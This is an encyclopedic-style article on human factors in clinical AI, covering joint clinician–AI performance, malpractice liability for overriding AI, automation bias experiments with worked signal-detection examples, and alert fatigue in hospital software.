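# Human factors and cognitive systems engineering of AI in clinical care

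## Studying the clinician and the AI as one system

Human factors, or ergonomics, is the study and design of work so that people, tools, tasks and organisations function well and safely together. Its practitioners try to improve results by changing equipment, procedures and surroundings rather than by telling staff to behave differently. Much of what they know about automation comes from aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, where computers took over large parts of the work in the 1970s and 1980s. In hospitals they study, among other things, clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician advice, a prediction or a warning about a particular patient. Examples include programs that mark a possible bleed on a brain scan or suggest a dose of chemotherapy.

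Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of the monitoring, diagnosing and planning that people and machines do together. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods set out the approach in 1983. Its central idea is to treat the human and the machine as one unit, a joint cognitive system, and to judge that unit by what the two achieve together. Knowing that a program reads scans more accurately than the radiologists who use it, for example, is not enough to predict how accurate a radiologist will be with the program. That also depends on how many of the program's errors the radiologist catches and how many of its correct findings the radiologist rejects.

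### The machine that is usually correct

Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* (1985) gives the fullest early argument for the approach. Woods examined an imaginary "computer consultant" of the sort that AI researchers were then building, often for doctors. The user starts a session and supplies the data the program asks for. The program gives an answer, or several ranked by likelihood. The user may ask for an explanation, which usually amounts to a justification of the answer, and then either acts on the answer or overrides it.

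Designers of such programs judged them mainly by whether their answers were usually correct. Woods's example is a 1979 evaluation of a program that chose antibiotics. Designers considered the user only afterwards. On Woods's account, they used the human to connect the machine to the world, which left the human to fetch data and filter out bad answers. When doctors declined to follow the programs, designers treated the reluctance as a problem with the doctors. One proposal that Woods quotes would have let physicians type in the facts they considered important even if the program made no use of them.

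A person who filters the machine's answers is still responsible for the outcome and has, in principle, the authority to override the machine. In practice, they can only accept or reject its answer, and Woods saw a danger of what he called a responsibility/authority double bind. Some users will routinely reject the machine's answers, finding or inventing grounds to think it unreliable. Others will stop deciding and always follow it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. Referring a patient to a human specialist avoids this bind because people generally hand over authority and responsibility together.

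Woods also had reservations about users working out an answer alone and then comparing it with the machine's. The user and the machine would do the same job when they might have contributed different things, and the user would need skills that may fade after years of checking a machine's work. Researchers in 1985 knew little about how well people filter another decision maker's answers, though Woods was already modelling the problem and experiments on clinicians followed.

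Woods's alternative starts from what goes wrong in the existing work. If doctors fix on an early diagnosis and stop considering others, a program that gives its own diagnosis may narrow their thinking further, while one that lists alternatives could help. Woods wanted tools to offer "informative counsel": a warning that a plan lacks some precondition, a reminder of a relevant fact, or a report of a likely side effect. A few medical programs of the time already worked this way, by criticising the doctor's own plan. He also changed the test of a good system to whether human and machine together do better than either could alone.

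Most of this is reasoning about a hypothetical machine. The observations behind it came from decision aids without AI, a report on a steel mill, and studies of a university's computer advice service, where advisers who took control of the conversation tended to solve a nearby problem instead of the user's real one. None of this work measured diagnostic performance. But Woods did make a testable prediction that the person and machine together would probably do no better than the machine alone, and might do worse.

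People keep making this proposal, which suggests that it has not become standard practice. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) describes the move from superhuman performance to support for human reasoning as "a radical shift". The concept has also changed a little. Woods thought of the machine as something like a member of the doctor's staff, whereas *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) describes the joint system as two cognitive agents that collaborate under human leadership.

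### The price of disagreeing

Malpractice law offers a way to test the double bind, because a clinician may have to pay damages for mistakenly overriding an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), a November report for the news site Axios, describes mock-jury research on such cases. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University published the main experiment in the journal *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

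Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes how the study presented two invented lawsuits to more than 1,300 lay people. A radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality, which Axios identifies as lung cancer, in the other. Each participant read one of five versions, assigned at random. One version involved no AI. In the others, an AI system had either missed the abnormality too or flagged it, and some participants also learned how often the system made errors.

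The radiologist made the same mistake throughout, but the jurors' verdicts varied with the AI's role. In the brain bleed case, a little over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story contained no AI, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9 per cent did when the AI had flagged it. In the lung cancer case, 78.7 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer. When both radiologist and AI had missed the bleed, telling participants what share of the AI's all-clear results were wrong reduced the proportion siding with the patient from a half to a third. Fewer participants also sided with the patient when they were given error rates for an AI that the radiologist had disagreed with.

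Bernstein's team then varied how the radiologist worked, in a study published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, reports that 106 of 142 participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result available. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53 per cent) did, which is close to the result for no AI in the earlier experiment. The design cannot separate the effect of the extra reading from the effect of forming a view before seeing the AI's.

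The double reading that protects radiologists here is the strategy Woods thought wasteful, in which people compare the machine's answer with their own, and it takes time that radiologists may not have. They can also escape the bind by ordering another test, an option Woods did not discuss. Grayson Baird, a co-author, expects radiologists to do this "because the cost of disagreeing with it [the AI] is too high", which is nearly Woods's own wording (Penn State, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026). Baird adds that patients then bear the anxiety of the follow-up and everyone shares the expense.

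These experiments are biased in the AI's favor because the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. A different experiment removes some of this bias. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to rate, from 1 to 7, how reasonable a doctor's decision was in a case where a cancer patient had come to harm. The AI had recommended either the standard chemotherapy dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. The scenario repeats one that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested on Americans in 2020 for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*

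| What the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.74 |

*Mean ratings by American adults, from Tacconelli and colleagues.*

With the treatment and the harm held fixed, participants rated the doctor's decision about 0.4 of a point less reasonable when it went against the AI's advice, whether or not the treatment was standard. This comparison isolates the effect of disagreeing with the AI fairly well, and the effect is not large. When the AI recommended something unusual, participants judged accepting (5.16) and rejecting (5.03) the advice about equally reasonable. Doctors therefore have less freedom when the AI recommends standard care than when it departs from it. German physicians, who stand in for the experts that German courts appoint, showed the same overall pattern but gave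 higher ratings throughout. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not keep doctors from using AI, though they base this on a single cancer scenario and assume throughout that harm has occurred.

All this pushes doctors towards accepting the AI's advice, but interviews also show the opposite reaction. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, showed 19 American physicians a mock-up of a tool that recommends drugs. The physicians wanted to look for what the tool had left out, such as a patient's inability to get to the pharmacy, rather than simply accept or reject its advice. But they also worried about being held responsible. "It's my license that's on the line, not the AI's," one said. They were used to safety warnings in the electronic record, where a click is filed as proof that the doctor has reviewed the risk. They could not tell whether a click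 on an AI recommendation would count in the same way, so they would avoid the tool's output.

There is therefore some evidence for both of Woods's bad outcomes, and the legal pressure is mainly towards deference. Mock-juror studies measure how overriding the AI affects a doctor's legal risk, and interviews record what doctors expect to do, but neither shows how doctors decide about actual patients. The American Medical Association has called for laws that shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws would ease the responsibility half of the bind but would not change the design of the tools.

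### From cockpits to insulin pumps

In 2019 Mark Sujan, a British human factors specialist, and eight colleagues applied this way of thinking to machine learning in hospitals. They did not dispute that the new systems performed well on many tasks, but they objected that developers kept comparing an algorithm with clinicians on one narrow task, often with small samples. Independent evaluations and prospective trials in real care were rare. In one outside audit, 23 symptom checkers for patients had listed the right diagnosis first in only about a third of test cases. Most clinical AI would also be used alongside doctors, nurses and other machines, and few people had studied how it worked in that setting.

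*Human Factors and Ergonomics in Healthcare AI* (2021), from the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, the British professional body, describes the use of Google Health's program for detecting diabetic eye disease in clinics in Thailand. The program had matched specialists on stored images, but in the clinics it rejected many photographs as too poor to read, including some that human readers could manage, and staff lost time retaking them. As late as 2025, *SimClinician* described a field that had evaluated decision support by its predictive accuracy, even though the value of that support lies in how clinicians accept, override or defer to it.

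The complaint rests on a broader claim by Sujan's group that automation changes what people do. Designers tend to assume instead that a machine takes over a task and leaves the rest of the work as it was. The group discussed five areas where these changes could harm patients, with much stronger support for some than for others.

Automation bias has the most evidence behind it. It means relying on an automated aid so heavily that one follows its wrong advice or misses what it fails to flag. Sujan's group cited experiments in which wrong advice made clinicians worse at reading mammograms and electrocardiograms and at prescribing. They also gave examples from transport. In 1985 an engine failed on a China Airlines Boeing 747 near San Francisco. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew, who discovered the failure only when they disengaged the autopilot and the aircraft rolled into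 a dive. In a more recent study, 49 drivers had heard about the limits of a partly automated car, yet within a week they were spending about 80 per cent of the journey on their phones or reading.

The group mostly asked questions about loss of skill, such as whether staff who see only the images an AI selects will still be able to read the rest. They also described a possible vicious circle, in which developers train algorithms on the judgements of clinicians whose skill has declined. Clinical evidence on this came later.

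*Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, 2020) illustrates handover with its main example, a detailed future scenario involving an insulin pump of a kind not yet in use. A 68-year-old with type 2 diabetes is in intensive care with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A device continuously measures the patient's blood sugar, and the pump adjusts the insulin, within limits, according to how the patient has responded so far. When the blood sugar stops responding, a person has to take back control. The designers must have decided beforehand when that happens, who takes over, what information that person receives and through what channel.

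Each choice has a drawback. An alarm that sounds only after the pump has clearly failed will be accurate but late. An alarm based on a forecast gives the nurse time to prepare but will sometimes be false, and frequent false alarms are also harmful. Designers must also choose whether the message should report only that the pump cannot control the patient's blood sugar, or include the recent adjustments and a projection. It could sound at the bedside or reach a doctor elsewhere as a text. Clinicians have set formats for handing over to each other, such as SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). Sujan's group asked whether machines need a similar format. They did not propose one, and three years later they were still recommending that someone develop it.

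The pump also illustrates the problem of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An anaesthetist has situation awareness when they notice a change in heart rate, work out the cause and can foresee how the patient will respond to a drug. A nurse who no longer sets the insulin rate has fewer chances to develop this awareness, and may have several pumps to monitor. The pump's software can also lack information. If a doctor gives a drug by hand and nobody records it, the software will calculate the next dose as though the drug had not been given, because it relies on recorded data.

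The 2019 argument about contact with patients is openly speculative. A patient may notice a dislodged needle before any sensor does, but needs somebody to tell. If automation leads a hospital to employ fewer nurses, there may be nobody nearby. Automation may instead give nurses more time to talk with patients, a possibility the group mentioned but left open.

Sujan's group conceded that clinical systems are not necessarily comparable with aircraft and cars, and the differences are considerable. Sujan and colleagues cite research in which a driver needed up to 8 seconds to regain full control of a car, which travels more than 200 metres in that time at motorway speed. Blood sugar changes over minutes and hours. A driver who looks at a phone is neglecting their only task, but a nurse who looks away from a pump is probably attending to another patient, so "keep watching" is poor advice on a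 ward. An autopilot acts, while most clinical decision support only advises, so Woods's consultant is a closer model for it. The aviation evidence on skill is also mixed. When researchers tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator, the pilots' manual control had held up well, but their mental work, such as tracking position without a map display, had suffered. Accident reports that name over-reliance as the cause of a crash are also prone to hindsight bias, as CIEHF later acknowledged.

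The comparison still holds in one respect. The autopilot over the Pacific masked a failing engine by compensating for it. A pump that keeps raising the insulin dose to hold a septic patient's blood sugar steady could mask the patient's deterioration in the same way, because the glucose reading on the screen would stay normal.

### What the eight principles add

*Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence* (Sujan, Pool and Salmon, 2022) condenses the CIEHF white paper, which had more than 30 contributors. The principles cover situation awareness, workload, automation bias, explanation and trust, human–AI teaming, training, relationships between people, and ethical issues. About half of these were also on the 2019 list. The 2019 item on loss of skill is now a call for training, with protected time during working hours, and handover is now part of teaming.

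The white paper's workload principle is new, and a useful correction to the promise that AI will save time. The paper cites an American emergency department where physicians spent around 40 per cent of their time entering data and less than 30 per cent on direct patient care. Software that needs data can add to that load. The principle on explanation is also new, and Sujan and colleagues want explanation to be a dialogue in which the clinician can question a recommendation, rather than a fixed account of how the algorithm reached it. They expect this to reduce automation bias, which is optimistic, because two years earlier the 2020 paper had called the evidence for such remedies "far from clear". The ethical principle covers fairness, privacy and autonomy.

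Sujan and colleagues' discussion of trust returns to Woods's bind. An AI system can log every action, and clinicians will want to know how investigators would use those logs after an accident. Sujan and colleagues warn that clinicians may become less willing to accept AI if they are blamed unless they can prove they were not at fault. The physicians Mansi and colleagues interviewed in effect confirmed this.

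The principles are useful as a checklist for designers. They are much less help to a hospital choosing between two products, because none of them sets a minimum standard. Products can be tested against Woods's criterion of joint performance. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) describe a procedure for measuring how an AI aid affects the people who use it, to help decide whether to deploy it. They also report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that bad predictions from an AI tend to make human experts perform worse.

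## Automation bias: following wrong advice in diagnosis

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Clinicians make an error of commission when they act on wrong advice, such as by giving antibiotics for a pneumonia the patient does not have. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the software did not flag. Most experiments study errors of commission, which are easier to stage because researchers can show clinicians a wrong answer and record whether they follow it.

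### Telling bias from good sense

A clinician who gives a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice might have given it anyway. To rule this out, some researchers record the clinician's answer before showing the advice, and count only the cases in which the clinician then changes a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) use this strict definition in *Stuck on Suggestions*, a study of pathologists.

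They also measure anchoring, in which one piece of information pulls a later judgement towards itself, whether or not it is any good. If a clinician's first estimate is I, the AI's advice is A and the clinician's final estimate is F, the weight of advice is

(F − I) / (A − I)

When measuring how much weight a clinician gives to advice, 0 means they ignored it and 1 means they adopted it outright. Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20 per cent of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40 per cent and settles on 30, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. Averaging like this is often sensible, because it tends to cancel some of the error in two independent estimates of similar quality. But direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells. If the true figure is 20 per cent, anchoring on the AI estimate has led the pathologist to approve an unsuitable sample,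 which is automation bias.

Following AI advice that turns out to be wrong can also be reasonable. A family doctor who defers to a specialist will sometimes be misled, but people wouldn't usually call that a bias if the specialist is right far more often. Deferring to software with a better record than its user is similar, provided the user had no good evidence that the particular answer was wrong. Experiments rarely establish whether the user had such evidence.

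Under-reliance, or rejecting or ignoring correct advice, gets less attention than over-reliance and can do more harm. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 diagnoses from ear images, before and after seeing an AI's answer. They initially disagreed with the AI in 499 cases. They were right in 96 per cent of the 395 cases where they switched to its answer, and in 32 per cent of the 104 cases where they rejected it. Professors rejected the AI's answer more often than junior colleagues did, but were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it.

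Overall, the clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. Only 13 of those 46 meet the strict definition of automation bias. In the other 33, the clinician's first answer was right and the AI gave the same answer, but the clinician switched to a wrong one.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Early studies of clinicians used software that read electrocardiograms or advised on prescriptions. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2012 review in which clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. They also cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice raises the likelihood of a wrong decision by 26 per cent, which would turn 20 mistakes in 100 cases into about 25.

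Wrong advice from machine-learning systems had the same effect. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021), clinicians chose antidepressants with 36 per cent accuracy without advice, 38 per cent with right advice and 30 per cent with wrong advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners' accuracy in diagnosing skin lesions fell by 24 percentage points after wrong advice, while their confidence rose slightly.

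Doctors trained to use AI can still follow its wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians error-free recommendations and the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

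Graders who did not know each physician's group scored the first group's diagnostic reasoning at 84.9 per cent on average and the second group's at 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the second.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group that worked without advice. On the flawed cases, the second group was misled and also lacked the good advice that the first group received. Attributing the whole difference to automation bias therefore slightly overstates the bias.

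In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice an AI's mistake as evidence of it accumulates. They recruited 241 self-described doctors online and analysed the answers of the 223 who passed the attention checks. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive, but the labels were worthless because the drug had the same effect on everyone. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

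In the first experiment, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. The doctors treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others, when the right answer was 50 for both groups. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, since 70 per cent of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others, when the right answer was 0.

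The doctors misjudged the drug partly because they did not gather the evidence they needed. Doctors can discover that a drug is useless only by leaving some patients untreated, and in the second experiment the average doctor did so with only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients. But missing evidence does not explain the rating for the other group. The doctors left about 19 of those 30 patients untreated, most of whom would have recovered, and still rated the drug at 47.

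Vinas and colleagues concede that this may have been sensible deference. The doctors knew nothing about the disease, and nobody had told them that the AI was untested. Deference explains their treatment decisions fairly well, but it is a weaker explanation for their ratings, in which they judged what the drug had done.

It is also unclear how much it matters that the advice is automated. The same team had earlier found the same pattern in lay people when it did not present the labels as the work of an AI. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist. Doctors may be inclined to trust anything that looks like expert advice.

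Rosbach and colleagues used a working image model's own errors instead of invented ones. Their 28 participants, nearly all pathologists, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the model's estimate on the screen. They had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the experts followed its advice across the 25 per cent line. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38. Those 38 cases are 7 per cent of all the estimates, which is the study's automation bias rate. The average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12, so the AI made the experts more accurate on average, although it caused more wrong decisions at the line than it corrected.

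The 7 per cent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often experts followed the AI when it was wrong. However, some estimates would have crossed the threshold after two weeks even without the AI, and no group repeated the task unaided to show how many.

These harmful switches occurred 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, though a difference could easily go undetected with such small numbers. Under time pressure, the average error in these cases grew from 19 points to 28, and across all estimates the experts gave the AI more weight (0.54 against 0.48). More experienced experts gave it less weight.

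### How accurate is the pair?

Woods used signal detection theory to analyse how well people filter a machine's answers. In that theory, an observer's performance depends on how well they can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence they demand before acting. Here the signal is a correct recommendation. A clinician who demands more evidence can reject more advice than a colleague without being any better at telling good advice from bad.

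An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. An AI is right in 90 per cent of cases. The clinician accepts 90 per cent of its right advice and 50 per cent of its wrong advice. After rejecting advice, the clinician finds the correct answer 70 per cent of the time if the advice was right and 40 per cent of the time if it was wrong. The accuracy of the pair is

0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7) + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.893

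or 89.3 per cent. The clinician alone would manage 67 per cent (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.4) and the AI alone 90 per cent. Having the AI helps the clinician enormously, but having the clinician makes the result slightly worse than the AI's own. In 1,000 cases, the clinician rescues 20 that the AI got wrong and spoils 27 that it got right.

| How the clinician responds | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy of the pair |
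|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 90% | 50% | 89.3% |
| Spots more of the AI's errors | 90% | 30% | 90.1% |
| Distrusts all advice more | about 78% | 30% | about 87% |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |

Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell good advice from bad as d′ = z(right advice accepted) − z(wrong advice accepted), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. In the original example, d′ is about 1.3. If the clinician gets better at spotting the AI's errors, and so accepts only 30 per cent of wrong advice while still accepting 90 per cent of right advice, d′ rises to about 1.8. A clinician who only becomes more suspicious also accepts 30 per cent of wrong advice, but d′ stays at 1.3 and they reject so much good advice that the clinician and AI together do worse than before. Telling doctors to be more suspicious could therefore make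 diagnosis less accurate.

Under-reliance does slightly more damage than automation bias in this example. If the clinician rejected all the wrong advice and changed nothing else, the pair would reach 91.3 per cent. If the clinician instead accepted all the right advice but still accepted half of the wrong advice, the pair would reach 92 per cent.

### Letting the AI decide

If a clinician and an AI together do worse than the AI alone, the obvious suggestion is to leave the decision to the AI. This argument gets stronger as AI improves. A clinician with the same habits would lower the accuracy of an AI that is right 98 per cent of the time to about 95.5 per cent.

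In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians diagnostic cases, with or without access to a language model. Access made no significant difference to their scores, yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with access seem to have relied on the model too little, though they may also have prompted it less skilfully than the researchers did.

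The gap was much wider in a later test of Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. On 56 difficult cases, it found the correct diagnosis roughly four times as often as physicians did, according to Medical Economics. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which probably exaggerated the difference. Medical Economics also reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct final diagnosis first in 60 per cent of 377 complex real-world cases, against 15.9 per cent for 20 internal medicine physicians who reviewed 302 of them. A physician needs a good reason to overrule such a system on a case of this kind.

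But in both comparisons, clinicians made their diagnoses without seeing a patient in person. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is confused or looks far sicker than the notes suggest, and the software cannot. In the worked example, this knowledge would raise the clinician's chance of being right after rejecting wrong advice above 40 per cent, but these comparisons cannot show how high that chance is in practice. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, though a missed heart attack is much worse than a misnamed rash.

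The case for letting AI decide alone is therefore strongest for tasks such as reading certain images, where the software has nearly all the relevant information, and weaker for diagnosing a patient on a ward. The law is a further obstacle, since the European Union's AI Act expects people to oversee AI in high-risk fields such as health care. AHRQ, the American agency for research on health care quality, has warned that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output, so it matters whether anything can improve their reviewing.

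### Testing the remedies

Training is the most popular remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. The Pakistani physicians had 20 hours of training and still followed advice containing planted errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced automation bias, but 20 hours clearly did not prevent it.

Another idea is to have the AI withhold its advice when it is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this on 259 clinicians in nine US states. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur together and need different treatments. Each clinician handled three cases alone and six with an AI that scored the likelihood of each cause. For about half the clinicians, the AI withheld its wrong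 scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you".

| On the causes the AI mostly got wrong | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

*Averages from Jabbour and colleagues.*

Withholding the advice eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. The clinicians may have taken the absence of advice to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. If so, withholding advice to prevent errors of commission led to errors of omission. Clinicians who had used decision support before showed little of this effect, but they were also older and more often physicians, so their experience with decision support may not be the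 reason.

This is also close to a best case for withholding. Jabbour and colleagues used the right answers to choose which scores to hide, and also hid a few correct scores for realism. A system in a hospital would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so clinicians would still see the errors it made with high confidence.

Showing physicians how reliable the AI is looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes an experiment in which 72 physicians with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the uncertainty range is 1.4 to 13.9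 points.

The trial cannot separate the effect of the general figure from that of the traffic light, but another experiment suggests that the traffic light mattered. In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Seeing its record on similar past cases improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but seeing its overall accuracy did not. The participants may not have been physicians, so the study needs repeating with physicians. Still, the result is what signal detection theory would predict, because an overall figure can only raise or lower people's trust in all of the AI's advice, while a record on similar cases helps them judge which advice to trust.

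The traffic light has a weakness because the researchers calculated it by averaging ratings from three other language models. Those models may easily catch an error planted in ChatGPT's answer, but they could well share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself.

Explanations may increase automation bias, although Sujan and colleagues hoped they would reduce it. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covers a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people looked at images with AI advice. Adding an explanation sometimes did more harm than good, perhaps because it made the advice more persuasive.

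### Planted errors and real patients

It is unclear how well these findings apply to hospitals. In the Pakistani trial, half the recommendations in the treatment group were wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. It is hard to say which way this biases the result. Doctors may grow suspicious when errors are frequent and stop looking for them when they are very rare. Nobody's health was at stake, so the participants had less reason to double-check.

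Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object to how studies measure reliance on AI. Most experiments record whether a clinician accepted or rejected the AI's answer, but clinicians often accept only part of a recommendation or use it as a prompt to reconsider. A wrong suggestion may lead a doctor to order a test that reveals the right diagnosis, but a study that stops at the doctor's first answer would count this as harm.

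In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians in a physical simulation prescribed fluids and a drug that raises blood pressure. They changed a dose in 46 per cent of trials after seeing the AI's suggestion. But their initial doses had varied widely even though they all had the same information, so it is not obvious what counts as a correct dose, or whether the AI's suggestions led them away from one.

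Some reliance scores do not measure a clinical decision. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) had three physicians rank three AI models' answers to 315 cases, and counted it as over-reliance whenever a wrong answer came first. If all three answers to a case are wrong, any ranking counts as over-reliance.

These criticisms cast more doubt on the exact percentages than on the basic finding. Wrong advice made clinicians less accurate whether researchers invented the errors or a real model made them, in tasks as different as choosing antidepressants and counting tumour cells. Measuring how often this happens in practice requires trials in working services, such as those with emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen and clinicians in Kenya.

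## Alert fatigue: why clinicians stop responding to warnings

Clinicians also ignore software when it is right. Hospital record systems interrupt doctors and nurses with warnings about allergies, drug interactions, doses, overdue vaccinations and missing paperwork, and clinicians dismiss most of them. Alert fatigue is the decline in appropriate responses that results from seeing many warnings of little value. It is a form of under-reliance in which clinicians have learned from earlier warnings that the next one is rarely worth reading.

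### What an override rate leaves out

Hospitals usually track the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss, whether rightly or wrongly. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug-ordering software and found override rates from 46.2 to 96.2 per cent. But the experts who checked overrides against guidelines and patients' records judged 29.4 to 100 per cent of them appropriate, depending on the study. Often the patient had already taken the drug without trouble, or the doctor planned to monitor them. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts about drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, and found only 28 clinically relevant.

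An override rate does not show whether clinicians dismissed the right alerts. Suppose two doctors each see 100 alerts, of which ten matter. One acts on those ten and dismisses the rest. The other acts on ten pointless alerts and dismisses the rest, including all ten that matter. Both have an override rate of 90 per cent.

Wrong overrides do a lot of harm even when they are a small minority. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* cites an estimate that American clinicians overrode 57.6 million alerts about adverse drug events in 2014. About 5.5 million of these overrides, roughly one in ten, were wrong, and about 196,600 adverse drug events followed.

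### Measuring the decline

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, searched 22 systematic reviews that reported alert statistics for a measure of alert fatigue itself. Only one review gave an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue is present, and it used the number of alerts, which is the supposed cause of fatigue, as a stand-in. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

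Ray and colleagues propose detecting alert fatigue by looking for a statistically significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other influences. If the nurses on a ward respond appropriately to 80 per cent of alerts in the first three months and 60 per cent a year later, with similar patients and staffing, fatigue is a plausible explanation. If the figure was 60 per cent all along, the problem probably has another cause, perhaps the wording of the alerts.

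In one study that Ray's team discuss, doctors wrongly overrode warnings about drug interactions more often than other kinds, although these were not the warnings they overrode most overall. General fatigue should have affected all kinds of alert about equally. The doctors may instead have underestimated the danger of interactions, in which case a hospital would help more by wording the warnings more clearly than by showing fewer alerts.

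Ray's team call their proposal hypothetical, and nobody has yet validated it. It would also be expensive, because someone must judge whether each response was appropriate. A doctor already desensitised by another hospital's software would show no fall.

Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. The doctors said they sometimes did not notice an alert, and sometimes recognised it from its title or color and dismissed it without reading it, which one called "so mindless". At other times they struggled to work out what an alert meant or what to do about it. Only this struggle consistently felt tiring, and some doctors eventually clicked through such alerts to avoid the effort.

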